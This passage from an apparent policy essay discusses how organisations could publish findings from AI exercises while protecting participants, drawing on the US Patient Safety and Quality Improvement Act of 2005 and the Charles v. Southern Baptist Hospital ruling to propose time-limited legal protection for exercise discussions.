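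This gives companies a good legal reason to fix the problems an exercise reveals, but it also adds to the temptation to keep the write-up vague. A finding such as "communication could be improved" is safe to write because it doesn't identify anything specific to fix.

### Publishing the finding and protecting the speaker

An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by separating what the exercise found from who said what. A published summary can list gaps, owners and deadlines without identifying the engineer who admitted that she had never read the shutdown procedure. The organisation can also leave names out of its notes from the start. If a court needs details that would help an attacker, it can often let the claimant's lawyers read them without making them public.

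Legislators can go further and protect the analysis itself. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations, and claimants generally cannot obtain them. Claimants can still obtain the patient's medical records and other documents that exist separately. An equivalent law for AI exercises could protect the players' discussion.

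Such a law would tempt companies to put embarrassing records into the protected category. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a hospital argued that the 2005 Act protected incident reports it had placed in its patient safety system. Florida's Supreme Court disagreed, because state law required the hospital to keep those reports anyway.

A law on AI exercises could deal with delay by putting a time limit on the protection it gives. The discussion would stay protected while the company worked on the gaps, but protection for a gap would end if the company missed its own published deadline without a good reason. Companies might respond by setting distant deadlines, so someone outside the company would have to approve them.
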